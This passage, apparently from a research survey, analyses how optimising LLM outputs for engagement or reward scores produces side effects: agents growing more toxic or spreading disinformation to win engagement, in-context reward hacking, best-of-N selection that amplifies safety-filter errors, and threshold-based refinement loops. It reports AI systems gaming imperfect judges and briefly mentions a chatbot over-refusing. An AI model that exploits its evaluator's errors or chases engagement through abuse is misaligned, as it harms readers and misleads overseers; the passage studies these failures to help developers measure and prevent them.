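The best-of-N calculation from the first section shows how this happens. Suppose that engagement and toxicity both follow a standard normal distribution among an agent's drafts, with a weak correlation of 0.2. The most engaging of 100 drafts is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean for engagement, and therefore 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 standard deviations above the mean for toxicity. If 5% of all drafts are too toxic to publish, about 12% of the drafts selected this way will be too toxic to publish.

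Suppose the agent relies on a poor judge of engagement, whose error varies as much as engagement does and is unrelated to toxicity. The correlation between the judge's score and toxicity falls to 0.14, and the winner's toxicity rises by 0.35 standard deviations instead of 0.5. So a more accurate engagement score would make the posts more toxic, whereas in the essay loop a more accurate judge would have fixed the problem.

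Researchers don't always distinguish between the two problems. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of methods for learning from rewards, uses the term "in-context reward hacking" for both experiments and attributes it to loops in which the same model generates and judges the text. That explanation fits the essay experiment. But if readers do respond more to angry posts, an independent judge, or even a human audience, wouldn't make the Twitter agent more civil.

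Whether the loop has failed also depends on whose objective counts. An account owner who cares only about reach got what he wanted, though the result harms the people who read or appear in the posts. If he wanted reach without abuse, engagement measured only part of his objective, and he needs a second measure or a limit on toxicity.

### Better prompts and larger models

Telling the agent to stay civil may not be enough. Pan, Jones and colleagues found that better prompts don't reliably solve the problem. People may forget to mention a constraint, especially one that seems too obvious to write down, and the models in the experiments did not always follow the constraints they were given.

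Larger models didn't solve the problem either. In the essay experiment, by contrast, the gap between the judge's scores and the graders' was smaller with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5. The two problems may have different causes, which would explain the difference. A stronger model may judge essays more accurately, but greater ability doesn't weaken a link between anger and engagement, and a more capable model may be better at exploiting that link.

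### What a fixed test set misses

Safety tests often use a fixed list of prompts. The model answers each prompt once, and an evaluator scores the answers. Pan, Jones and colleagues argue that such tests miss the most harmful behaviour because they leave out the effects of feedback. The agent wrote the fourth library post in response to the success of the third, and a fixed list of prompts can't include posts that the agent hasn't written yet.

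Small changes can also add up. If a first post has a toxicity score of 0.02 and each round raises the score by 15%, the second post scores 0.023, a difference no tester would notice. After 10 rounds the score is 0.08, and after 20 it is 0.33. The 15% rate is invented, but any steady increase causes the same problem.

Adding recorded histories to the data set would help somewhat, but they would come from another model or an earlier version, and the model under test might have acted differently. Policy refinement is even harder to capture because the unsafe action may follow only from a particular error at a particular moment.

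Pan, Jones and colleagues therefore recommend feedback-aware evaluation. Such a test has to let the model's actions affect its later inputs, and run long enough for a trend to appear. The evaluator also has to measure qualities beyond those named in the task, because a test that tracked only engagement would have counted the Twitter agent as a success.

### Did the pursuit of engagement cause the toxicity?

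The agent's earlier posts might make it more toxic even without an engagement target. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) compares real users' replies with those of agents that were not asked to maximise engagement. About 5% of the real users' comments were toxic. Agents that had seen no examples of a user's comments wrote few toxic replies. Toxicity appeared once the agents had examples in their context, and larger models often wrote replies more toxic than those examples.

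Part of the rise in toxicity on Twitter could therefore be imitation. The model would exaggerate a mildly hostile post in its context, and the exaggerated version would become the next example. Researchers could test this by running the same loop with the engagement results removed or shuffled. If toxicity rose just as fast, the pursuit of engagement would not be the cause. Imitation could also be another reason why larger models didn't help.

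Toxicity also doesn't always attract engagement. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) examines a social network whose users, called Chirpers, are all language-model agents. Toxic Chirpers received more engagement overall than non-toxic ones. But 80% of toxic Chirpers got slightly more engagement on their non-toxic posts than on their toxic ones, while the other 20% got far more on their toxic posts.

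The comparison within an account matters more here, because an agent that refines its own posts learns from its own results. Most of these Chirpers would have learned to be slightly more civil, and a minority would have had a strong incentive to be abusive. An average over many agents could hide this split.

The toxicity scores are more trustworthy than those in CRITIC in one respect. The Twitter agent revised posts for engagement, not to change their toxicity scores, so the process did not reward exploiting the classifier's errors, and the classifier works as a held-out evaluator. But if posts become more political and name minorities more often, the classifier's bias may exaggerate the rise in toxicity. Human ratings of early and late posts would show how large the increase is.

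### How well models predict clicks

Simulated engagement is a weaker point. Jung and An (2026) compared models' predictions with real clicks in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*. They used 2,892 pairs of headlines with a statistically significant difference in click rates, taken from randomised tests in which the website Upworthy showed readers different headlines for the same article between 2013 and 2015.

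When asked which headline a reader would click, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3 chose the winner 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance. Claude Opus 5.5, a far stronger model, chose it 72.1% of the time. After Jung and An trained Qwen3 on clicks from earlier tests, its accuracy rose to 86.5%.

The untrained Qwen3 model also preferred headlines with question marks, although these tended to get fewer clicks. A loop that used it as a judge could keep adding questions, raising its engagement score while real readers lost interest. The loop would then be optimizing for the wrong thing, in addition to any side effects it caused.

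These results come from one publisher more than a decade ago, and simulated readers sometimes do better. When Jung and An gave a model a particular user's reading history, it predicted clicks on news about as well as a model trained on clicks. Still, a rise in simulated engagement is weak evidence that people would have reacted more. The rise in toxicity doesn't depend on how good the simulated audience was, because toxicity is a property of the posts themselves. It is therefore uncertain whether there was a real trade-off between engagement and toxicity.

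### Later experiments with simulated audiences

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained newer models on an audience's reactions instead of showing them their own earlier posts, and looked for disinformation and encouragement of harmful behaviour instead of toxicity. The models wrote posts about news articles. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty users, each with a personality. Each user commented on two posts about the same article and chose the one they preferred. The training taught the models to write more like the winning posts and, in one version, also to predict the users' comments.

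The table shows that version's results on new articles. GPT-4o checked the posts for both kinds of harm, and El and Zou had people check its accuracy.

| Model | Wins against the untrained model | Disinformation, before | After | Harmful encouragement, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% | 1.60% | 1.86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

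El and Zou highlight a 188.6% increase in disinformation for Qwen, or about 3 more posts in 100. One of the posts reports 80 deaths from a bombing where the source article gives at least 78. Disinformation fell for Llama. Harmful encouragement rose for both models, but only by 3 or 4 posts in 1,000. The side effect therefore depends on the model and the type of harm, even with the same audience and training.

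The models made these errors even though they were instructed to stay truthful, which is consistent with the earlier finding about prompts. However, El and Zou's results for sales pitches suggest that competition may not explain all of the increase. With the simpler version of the training, Qwen's win rate rose by less than 0.1 percentage points, yet the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.91% to 1.43%. Training on randomly chosen pitches would have shown how much of this rise came from the training itself.

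El and Zou also tested one of their trained models, a Llama model, with human participants, who preferred its product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This supports the simulated gains for sales, but El and Zou did no such test for social media posts.

### Real audiences

Companies have optimised text for real engagement, though with different safeguards and measurements. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a model at Meta that rewrites advertisements. They trained a reward model on the click rates of past ads that differed only in their text, then trained the rewriting model to score well on it. In a ten-week randomised test with 34,849 advertisers, the click rate was about 3.3% of views, compared with about 3.1% for a model trained only to imitate good ads, a relative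 increase of 6.7%.

This shows that optimising for engagement can work on people. It provides little information about side effects, because the main results cover clicks and the number of ad versions, not accuracy or tone. Jiang and colleagues noticed that the writer tended to produce long texts, so they added a penalty for length. They say that creativity and adherence to the advertiser's instructions still need attention.

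The design also differs from the Twitter loop in two ways that probably make it safer. An advertiser has to select each text before anyone sees it, and the model learned from a fixed set of past results. Jiang and colleagues suggest feeding the results of the model's own ads back into its training, which would create a feedback loop.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes such repeated optimisation for a chatbot on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Engagement grew over nine months, while violations of instructions fell by 78%. Some versions refused too many harmless requests, sounded preachy or overused emojis, but the developers say later versions reliably corrected these faults. Although this is a company's account of its own product, it suggests that side effects needn't accumulate if developers measure them and act on the results. *RLNVR* (2025), which proposes training on real engagement,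 warns that a model may learn to write sensational or controversial text, and recommends quality constraints and human review.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), a six-month field experiment, gives some idea of the trade-off between toxicity and engagement with real users, though it tested ways of reordering social media feeds rather than text written by models. Promoting posts that bridge political divides and demoting toxic ones significantly reduced polarisation, as did adding news. The paper describes the relationship between polarisation, platform use and user experience as a complex trade-off, so a platform can't assume that making a feed less toxic will leave engagement unchanged, or that it will reduce engagement much.

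## A safety filter followed by selection of the highest score

One way to keep the Twitter agent civil is to discard every draft that a toxicity classifier flags and post the most engaging of the rest. Developers often design chatbots the same way. The system draws N drafts, a filter removes those whose safety score is below a threshold, and a reward model picks the remaining draft with the highest quality score. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, call this procedure constrained best-of-N. They prove that it can return unsafe texts more often as N grows, even if the filter is almost always right.

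### Contamination and amplification

The failure has two stages. In the first, contamination, some unsafe drafts pass the filter. In the second, amplification, these drafts get higher quality scores than the safe ones, so the selected draft is a false pass.

Suppose the agent writes 1,000 posts against the library cut. The filter discards 300, and 7 of the remaining 700 are abusive in words it doesn't detect. If the agent posted one of the 700 at random, the risk of abuse would be 1%. But it posts the most engaging one, and if anger attracts readers, that is probably one of the seven. A developer who tests the filter on ordinary drafts would measure the 1%, which is a poor estimate of the risk that the agent will post abuse.

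### The tail condition

Let s(t) be the probability that a single draft is a safe passer with a quality score above t, and u(t) the same probability for an unsafe passer. If no safe passer scores above t and at least one unsafe passer does, the system returns an unsafe text. With N independent drafts, the probability of this is

(1 − s(t))^N − (1 − s(t) − u(t))^N.

The first term is the chance that none of the safe texts that pass the filter scores above t. The second term subtracts the chance that no passing text, safe or unsafe, scores above t. The bound holds for any t, so the risk of returning an unsafe text is at least the formula's highest value over all t.

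In the simplest case, no safe draft that passes the filter ever scores above t. Then s(t) = 0, and the risk is at least 1 − (1 − u)^N, where u is the share of all drafts that are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe draft that passes it.

| Drafts (N) | Minimum risk if u = 1% | Minimum risk if u = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% |
| 5,000 | over 99.9% | 99% |

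Reducing u by a factor of ten, for example with a better filter, allows about ten times as many drafts at the same risk. The risk still approaches the same level as the number of drafts grows.

Safe passers usually can get high scores too, only less often. The general theorem covers this case by letting the bar rise with N. If there is a bar t_N for each N such that

N · s(t_N) → 0 and N · u(t_N) → ∞,

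then the probability of returning an unsafe text approaches 1. The first expression is the expected number of safe passers above the bar, and the second is the expected number of unsafe ones. The condition means that unsafe passers have the heavier upper tail of quality scores, so that they outnumber safe passers by an ever larger factor as the bar rises.

Unsafe drafts that pass the filter can meet this condition even if they are rare and mostly get low scores. In a simulation by Wachi and colleagues, 39% of drafts were safe and passed the filter, with a true quality of 0.8. Another 1% were unsafe but also passed, with a true quality of 0.2. The filter correctly rejected the other 60%. The quality score had a normally distributed error, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for the safe drafts that passed and 1.0 for the unsafe ones. With one draft, 2.3% of the returned texts were unsafe. With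 8,192 drafts, 99.96% were unsafe, and the average true quality had fallen from 0.79 to 0.20. A rough calculation from the same numbers puts the chance of returning an unsafe text at about 14% with 100 drafts and 70% with 1,000.

When the researchers gave both groups the same standard deviation of 0.2, the risk fell to zero by N = 32. In this case, drawing more drafts made the system safer because the safe texts were better and the quality score was accurate enough to reflect this. Yano and colleagues found the same kind of competition between right and wrong answers, but no filter had already removed most of the wrong ones.

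A small average error in the filter doesn't rule out the failure. Wachi and colleagues construct an example with only two possible texts. The unsafe one has probability ε, just reaches the filter's threshold b, and gets a slightly higher quality score than the safe one. Because the unsafe text is rare, the filter's root-mean-square error is only b√ε. If ε is one in 10,000 and b is 0.95, this error is less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. But with 30,000 drafts, there is a 95% chance that at least one is unsafe, and the system then returns the unsafe text because it has the higher quality score.

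### Measured rates with chatbots

To test this on real models, Wachi and colleagues took 714 adversarial prompts from three benchmarks that measure whether chatbots comply with harmful requests. Qwen2.5 7B generated 256 answers to each prompt. The filter, Meta's Llama Guard 3, passed only answers it rated at least 95% likely to be safe. The researchers then selected the passing answer that the reward model Beaver scored highest. They repeated the experiment with a different reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, and with a different filter, Google's ShieldGemma.

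A separate classifier from HarmBench, one of the three benchmarks, decided which answers were unsafe. The table gives the share of returned answers that it labelled unsafe. It divides the rate at N = 256 into cases in which every passer was unsafe and cases in which an unsafe passer outscored all the safe ones. (Rounding explains the small differences in the sums.)

| Filter and reward model | N = 1 | N = 256 | Every passer unsafe | Unsafe passer outscored safe ones |
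|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 12.1% | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

With a single draft there is nothing to choose from, so all of the risk comes from contamination. With 256 drafts, at least one safe draft passed the filter for nearly every prompt, and a system that could recognise it would have been much safer than with a single draft. But Beaver often gave the highest score to an unsafe draft. With ShieldGemma as the filter, this happened in 35% of the cases in which both safe and unsafe drafts passed.

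The rates exclude prompts for which no draft passed the filter. This could distort the comparison, because a larger N lets the system answer difficult prompts that it would otherwise have declined. With ShieldGemma, the share of prompts with no passing draft fell from 14.2% to 1.3% as N grew. Wachi and colleagues therefore compared constrained best-of-N with picking at random from the drafts that passed, which answers the same prompts. With Llama Guard and Beaver, the risk from constrained best-of-N rose further above the risk from random choice as N grew.

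These rates are far below the certainty in the theorem. N stopped at 256, and the theorem applies to one prompt at a time. If unsafe responses that pass the filter have the heavier tail for 10% of prompts and the system becomes perfectly safe for the rest, the overall rate levels off at 10%. The increase with ShieldGemma is also small compared with the standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 points, although using the same prompts for both rates makes the comparison somewhat more precise.

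No people checked the answers, so some of the "unsafe" answers that Beaver favoured may be harmless ones that the HarmBench classifier misjudged. A second evaluator, GPT-5-mini, provides some support for the result. It gave high scores to answers that were both safe and useful, and its scores fell as N increased, while Beaver's rose.

### When unsafe texts score higher

Beaver and Skywork ranked the same answers after the same filter, so the difference between them comes entirely from the quality score. Beaver's training is a likely explanation, though Wachi and colleagues don't propose it. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained Beaver on human rankings of helpfulness and had annotators rank harmlessness separately. In one of their examples, an answer that complies with a request for how to become a serial killer ranks higher for helpfulness than a refusal because it is more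 complete and better structured.

Judging helpfulness and harm separately has advantages, and Dai and colleagues trained a second model to measure harm. But when a developer combines Beaver with a different filter, only that filter can reject a harmful answer. *BeaverTails* (2023), which describes an earlier stage of the project, reports no significant correlation between the helpfulness reward and the safety label. Unsafe answers could still be more common among those with the very highest scores, even if there is no correlation across all answers. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) lists safety among the qualities that its reward models capture well, so Skywork may have worked as a second safety check.

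The theorem doesn't depend on what the filter and the quality score measure, so it also applies to rewriting. Suppose a loop filters rewrites of the library comment by toxicity and keeps the one most similar to the original. A draft that only changes "you idiot" to "you id1ot" is almost identical to the original. If the classifier misses the misspelled insult, this draft will score higher on similarity than every rewrite that removes the insult. This is the simple case in the first table.

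A developer can also filter by meaning and select for low toxicity. Wang (2026), in *AMEND*, describes such a system, in which a language model writes rewrites in three different roles and separate critics score them for toxicity T, preserved meaning S and fluency F. The system requires S to be at least 0.72 and F at least 0.70. Among the rewrites that meet both thresholds, it picks the one with the highest value of

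0.55(1 − T) + 0.30S + 0.15F.

In this system, the equivalent of an unsafe response that passes the filter is a rewrite that has lost the original's meaning but still reaches the 0.72 threshold. Suppose a faithful rewrite has T = 0.20 and S = 0.90, while one that reverses the author's claim has T = 0.02 and S = 0.75. If both have a fluency of 0.95, the faithful rewrite scores 0.85 and the reversal scores 0.91, because the reversal's lower T outweighs its lower S.

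With few drafts this rarely matters. In Wang's experiment, texts that needed rewriting had an average of only 2.4 different candidates, and choosing among the three roles raised the combined score from 0.54 for the best single role to 0.59. That score relies on a list of toxic words and on word overlap with a human rewrite, so it could have missed reversed claims, but choosing among so few candidates can't make them much more common. *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a system for Tatar that generates 180 candidates and keeps the one with the highest combined score for neutrality and similarity. It has no hard filter, but the arithmetic is similar. If 1% of candidates had a flaw that made them score higher than all the good ones, the system would return a flawed text 84% of the time.

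A coarse quality score can prevent the tail condition from holding. Suppose a judge grades texts from 1 to 10, and 1% of the texts that pass the filter are unsafe. If 20% of these unsafe texts and 10% of the safe ones get a 10, then with a large N many texts will tie at 10, and about 2% of those will be unsafe. If the system breaks ties at random, the risk of selecting an unsafe text levels off at about 2% as N grows.

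Reward models whose extreme scores are rare offer less protection than one might expect. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found that the scores of two open reward models were consistent with light tails, meaning that very high scores are about as rare as in a normal distribution. They proved that optimisation then works well if the model's errors are also independent of true quality, but they doubt that this independence holds in practice. In constrained best-of-N, the result depends on how the errors of the safe and unsafe groups differ. Even if both are normally distributed, and therefore light-tailed, the highest score will eventually come from the unsafe group as N grows if that group's errors have a slightly larger standard deviation.

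*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) concludes that best-of-N avoids the most severe form of this failure for a broad class of reward distributions. That result puts an upper limit on the selected output's reward but doesn't determine whether the output is safe.

Developers can check for this problem before deployment by generating many drafts, applying the filter, and having people read the drafts that pass with the highest quality scores. If unsafe texts are more common among these than among all the drafts that pass, generating more drafts is likely to increase the risk.

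### Limiting how far selection may concentrate

If a system picks at random among the texts that pass the filter, it returns an unsafe text with probability κ, the share of passing texts that are unsafe. To improve quality, the system can favor some texts over others but limit how much it favors them. If it never makes a text more than 5 times as likely to be picked as it would be at random, unsafe texts that make up 1% of the passing texts can make up at most 5% of the results.

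Wachi and colleagues prove a more general limit. Let w be the factor by which a selection rule changes a text's probability compared with random choice, and let C be the average of w² over the passers. Random choice has C = 1. Sriraman and Block's variant of best-of-N, which picks at random from the top N/M drafts, has C = 20 if M is 20. The risk of returning an unsafe text then differs from κ by at most

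√((C − 1) · κ · (1 − κ)).

N doesn't appear in this bound, so with κ = 1% and C = 5, the risk stays below 21% however many drafts the system draws.

To keep C small, Wachi and colleagues adapt a method from Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*. The adapted version, constrained pessimistic sampling, first limits quality scores to a fixed range, so that one extreme score can't dominate. It then gives each passer with score r the weight

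max(0, (r − λ)/β)

and draws one passer with a probability proportional to its weight. The system sets the cut-off λ so that the weights average 1, and the developer chooses β. For example, take four passers with scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3. With β = 1, their chances are 0%, 8%, 33% and 58%. With β = 10, they are 21%, 24%, 26% and 29%, which is close to random choice.

This method guarantees that C is at most 1 plus the width of the score range divided by β. In the simulation, with a range of 4 and β = 1, C was therefore at most 5 and the risk at most 34%. The measured risk was only 1.5% to 2.4% for every N, and true quality stayed near 0.79. With β = 0.02, which makes the method behave more like plain selection of the highest score, 15% of the results were unsafe at N = 8,192.

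Wachi and colleagues stress that limiting concentration can't remove contamination. The method can't identify which of the texts that pass the filter are unsafe, so even at C = 1 the risk is still κ. It may also favour unsafe texts within the limit. When safe texts tend to get higher quality scores, weaker selection loses some of the resulting safety benefit. In the chatbot experiment with Skywork and N = 256, constrained pessimistic sampling returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for constrained best-of-N. With Beaver, its rate of unsafe answers stayed closer to that of random choice than the rate for constrained best-of-N did.

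The proofs cover only independent drafts that the system filters once and then ranks, so they don't apply to refinement loops. Wachi and colleagues suspect that a loop's feedback could amplify the filter's errors more strongly, but they haven't tested this.

### Softer selection for robot arms

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar remedy on a simulated robot arm, where the simulator can check whether the chosen action was really safe. A model proposed up to 75 short movements at a time. A verifier predicted the outcome of each movement and scored it for safety and for progress on the task, with equal weight on both scores. The researchers then introduced errors into the verifier's predictions, either by adding noise to the positions of objects or by making the predicted arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands.

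Across 60 test cases, more candidates still helped on average. The arm completed 43.8% of runs safely with one candidate, and with 75 it completed 47.0% using the flawed verifiers and 49.8% using an accurate one. But with the flawed verifiers, the share of runs with a safety violation fell only from 10.3% to 9.1%, compared with 4.5% for the accurate verifier. More candidates also made the results worse for some tasks. In one group of tasks near simulated people, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75, though the researchers chose this example after seeing the results.

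They then replaced selection of the highest score with a random draw in which a candidate's chance of being picked grows exponentially with its score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends this kind of hedging for text. The table compares the two methods at N = 75. For each error, it uses a setting that did well among the four tested.

| Verifier's error | Safe completion, highest score | Softer selection | Violations, highest score | Softer selection |
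|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Noisy object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

Khattar and colleagues call this a modest mitigation because no single setting was best for both measures under every error. The method probably performs slightly worse than the table suggests, because the favourable settings reported were found and tested on the same cases. Each completion rate is based on 600 runs and has a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

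Reweighting the two scores was less reliable. When the researchers fitted the weights to the simulator's accurate scores, violations fell slightly when the arm responded too strongly but rose with the other two errors. With noisy object positions, the best-fitting weight for the safety score was zero, presumably because the noise made that score nearly useless.

They also tried constrained best-of-N, which discards every movement the verifier predicts to be unsafe and chooses the remaining one with the most progress. With noisy positions, the number of decisions that selected an unsafe movement rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. Part of this increase may come from 268 decisions, probably in difficult situations, that the count of 95 leaves out because none of the 5 candidates passed the filter. With 50 or more candidates, at least one always passed.

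That explanation doesn't work for the other two errors, where the number of decisions hardly changed with N. Unsafe choices that the verifier had predicted to be safe rose from 17 to 50 when the predicted arm responded too weakly, and from 16 to 42 when it responded too strongly. The arm used the combined score in these runs, but a safety filter would have let the same movements through, and they would still have been selected.

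## What a score threshold does when it ends a loop

When a system picks the highest-scoring draft that passes a filter, every extra draft is another chance to select an unsafe one. Many refinement loops don't compare scores this way. CRITIC, for example, stops at the first draft with a toxicity score below 10%. If the drafts are independent, this rule doesn't amplify the filter's errors, however many attempts the loop allows.

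### The first draft to pass

Suppose a loop rewrites a comment by making a fresh attempt each time. An attempt has probability a of being a good pass, which meets the threshold and would also satisfy a careful reader, and probability b of being a false pass. Otherwise it misses the threshold and the loop tries again. To end with a false pass on attempt k, the loop must miss the threshold k − 1 times and then draw a false pass, which has the probability

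(1 − a − b)^(k−1) · b.

For a good pass on attempt k, a replaces the final b. The odds of a false pass to a good one are therefore b to a at every attempt, and the share of false passes among all texts that pass is

b / (a + b).

With a = 0.30 and b = 0.03, this share is 9%, whether the loop allows two attempts or two thousand. (These probabilities, like those in the examples below, are invented.)

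Stopping at the first text that passes the threshold is equivalent to picking at random from the texts that pass. In the simulation by Wachi and colleagues, 2.5% of the passing texts were unsafe, and random picks were unsafe at close to that rate regardless of the number of drafts.

The number of attempts still affects how many comments pass. With four attempts, 80% of comments pass, and 7% of all comments end as false passes. With unlimited attempts, every comment eventually passes, and 9% end as false passes.

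The formula applies to a single comment, but a and b vary between comments. Suppose 90 of 100 comments have a = 0.50 and b = 0.02. The other 10 resemble "Disabled people are a burden to society" and have no version that is both polite and faithful, so for them a = 0 and b = 0.05. With one attempt per comment, 5% of the passing texts are false. With up to 20 attempts, 10% are false, because the easy comments pass early while the other 10 keep being retried. A cap on attempts is therefore useful even when the drafts are independent.

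### When a stricter threshold makes things worse

A developer who finds too many false passes might tighten the threshold. Suppose this lowers each attempt's chance of a correct pass, a, from 0.30 to 0.05 and its chance of a false pass, b, from 0.03 to 0.02. The share of false passes among the passing texts then rises from 9% to 29%, and the average number of attempts needed rises from 3 to 14.

Tightening the threshold helps only if it reduces b by a larger factor than a. Here it divided a by 6 and b by only 1.5. This can happen if the original b of 0.03 combines two kinds of false pass: 0.01 for insults that the classifier underestimated and 0.02 for empty courtesies such as "Thank you for sharing your view". The insults score just under the old threshold, so the new one removes them all. The courtesies have some of the lowest possible toxicity scores, so any threshold strict enough to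 remove them would also remove the good rewrites.

Tightening the threshold would have worked well if all the false passes had been insults whose toxicity was scored too low. Developers can find out whether this is their situation by reading a sample of passing texts and checking whether the bad ones score near the threshold or far below it.

A bound in the paper by Wachi and colleagues contains the same conflict. Let the filter score safety from 0 to 1, with c as the lowest score it accepts, q as the chance that a draft passes, and ε as the filter's root-mean-square error. The share of unsafe texts among those that pass is then at most

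ε² / (c² · q).

A stricter threshold raises c, which lowers the bound, but also lowers q, which raises the bound. With ε = 0.1, moving from c = 0.80 and q = 0.50 to c = 0.95 and q = 0.10 raises the bound from 3% to 11%. The true share may be well below either figure. Another bound, on the quality lost because the filter rejects safe texts, is proportional to 1/(1 − c), so it quadruples between the same two thresholds.

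### When feedback changes the odds

In most refinement loops the drafts are not independent, because the reviser sees the previous draft and its score, so the probabilities a and b can change from round to round. Suppose that over three rounds a falls from 0.30 to 0.20 to 0.10, while b rises from 0.03 to 0.06 to 0.12. Of 10,000 comments, the following numbers would pass.

| Round | Comments still in the loop | Good passes | False passes | Share of passes that are false |
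|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 3,000 | 300 | 9% |
| 2 | 6,700 | 1,340 | 402 | 23% |
| 3 | 4,958 | 496 | 595 | 55% |
| Total | | 4,836 | 1,297 | 21% |

Across all rounds, 21% of passes are false, but in the third round most are. Without that round, the share would fall to 14%, and the developer would lose 496 good rewrites.

One reason to expect this pattern is that the comments that are easy to rewrite pass first, so later rounds work mostly on difficult ones. Another is that the feedback pushes the reviser toward whatever lowers the score, and once the insult is gone, deleting content may be the only way left to lower it.

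Feedback can also improve the odds. If the reviser learned from a critique that the draft had lost the fact about the library, a could rise with each round. With a = 0.30, 0.50 and 0.60 and b constant at 0.03, only 7% of the passing texts would be false. AEGIS's second threshold, for similarity to the original, is an attempt to supply such feedback. People would have to judge each round's passing texts separately to find out whether the odds improve or worsen in a particular loop.

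### Why the score is too high when the loop stops

A threshold also makes the accepted texts look better than they are, through the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. When two drafts are equally good, the loop is more likely to accept the one the evaluator overrates.

In the first section's model with normally distributed quality and error, a loop that stops at the first draft scoring at least 2 accepts drafts that average 2.6 in score but only 1.3 in quality. Fewer than one in five of these drafts have a quality of 2 or more.

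Rescoring the accepted texts with a held-out evaluator reveals the inflation. If the second evaluator is as noisy as the first but its errors are unrelated, its scores for these texts will average 1.3, the true figure. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, its scores will average 2.0, and the texts will appear just about good enough. A drop on rescoring is therefore good evidence of inflation, but a small drop may only mean that the two evaluators' errors are correlated.

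Rescoring the same text with a fixed version of a toxicity classifier is pointless because the score won't change. A language-model judge, however, can give the same text different scores, as GPT-3.5 did with the choral speaking essay. Suppose a mediocre essay has a 20% chance of reaching the threshold each time the judge grades it. Over five rounds with no improvement, it would have a 67% chance of passing. Requiring two separate gradings to reach the threshold in the same round would reduce that chance to 18%.

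### Other ways to stop

Developers can end a loop without relying on a threshold, and each rule has a typical weakness.

| Rule | The loop stops when | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rounds | it has made a set number of revisions | It keeps revising texts that were already good |
| Threshold with a cap | the score crosses a fixed value or the rounds run out | It accepts false passes, and at the cap it may return a draft that failed |
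| No further change | a revision leaves the text or its score no better than before | It may stop at a bad text or after a chance dip in the score |
| Convergence of meaning | successive drafts have almost the same meaning | It may miss a small edit that reverses a claim |

Two printed examples from the earlier experiments support stopping when the text no longer changes. In the choral speaking series, a loop that stopped at the repeated revision would have kept the student's closing joke. In CRITIC's failure case, stopping at the repeated text would have avoided the worse versions that followed, but it would also have meant abandoning the threshold.

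A looser version of the same rule stops the loop when the drafts converge in meaning, even if the wording still changes. The loop turns each draft into a vector, as PAN's similarity measure does, and stops when the distance between successive drafts' vectors (1 minus the cosine) stays small.

### A test of semantic early stopping

*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) compared several stopping rules on HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from more than one passage. A writer answered each question from the supplied passages, and a critic criticised the answer so that the writer could revise it. A judge scored the answers on qualities such as relevance and faithfulness to the passages, and a weighted average of these scores gave a quality score from 0 to 1. The writer, critic and judge all used the small model Llama 3.1 8B.

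The meaning-based rule stopped the loop when the distance between drafts was below 0.06 twice in a row. The full rule also stopped if the critic approved the answer or the quality score failed to rise. Both had a limit of six rounds. Shrivastava generated six drafts for each question once and then worked out where each rule would have stopped, so differences between the rules can't come from random variation in the drafts. The table shows the results for 60 test questions. Six rounds gave a quality score of 0.670.

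| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Tokens used, compared with six rounds | Change in quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft only | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |
| Three rounds | 3.0 | −53% | +0.001 |
| Convergence of meaning | 3.9 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Full rule with quality check | 2.4 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Best round, chosen in hindsight | 2.7 | +170% | +0.115 |

Shrivastava calls the full rule "counter-productive". It stopped after fewer rounds than the meaning-based rule but used more than twice as many tokens as the plain six-round loop, because the judge had to grade every draft. The grading didn't improve the answers, even though the judge had the correct answer to each question, which it wouldn't have in ordinary use. A rule that relied only on the critic's approval didn't help either, because it always ran for the full six rounds.

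The meaning-based rule used 38% fewer tokens without a detectable loss of quality. But a limit of three rounds saved more tokens, and stopping at the first draft gave the highest average score of any practical rule. The difference of 0.030 between the first draft and the sixth is not statistically significant, so the experiment shows that revision didn't help but doesn't establish that it did harm. HotpotQA answers are short, and Shrivastava notes that a longer writing task might benefit more from revision.

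Shrivastava takes the last row of the table as evidence that most questions had a much better draft somewhere in the series and that finding it is the open problem. But the same judge's scores both identified the best round and measured how good it was, so the row may overstate the gap. If all six drafts were equally good and chance alone gave their scores a standard deviation of 0.09, the highest of the six would still be about 0.11 above the average. Scoring the chosen drafts again with a different judge would show how much of the gap is real.

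### Convergence without correctness

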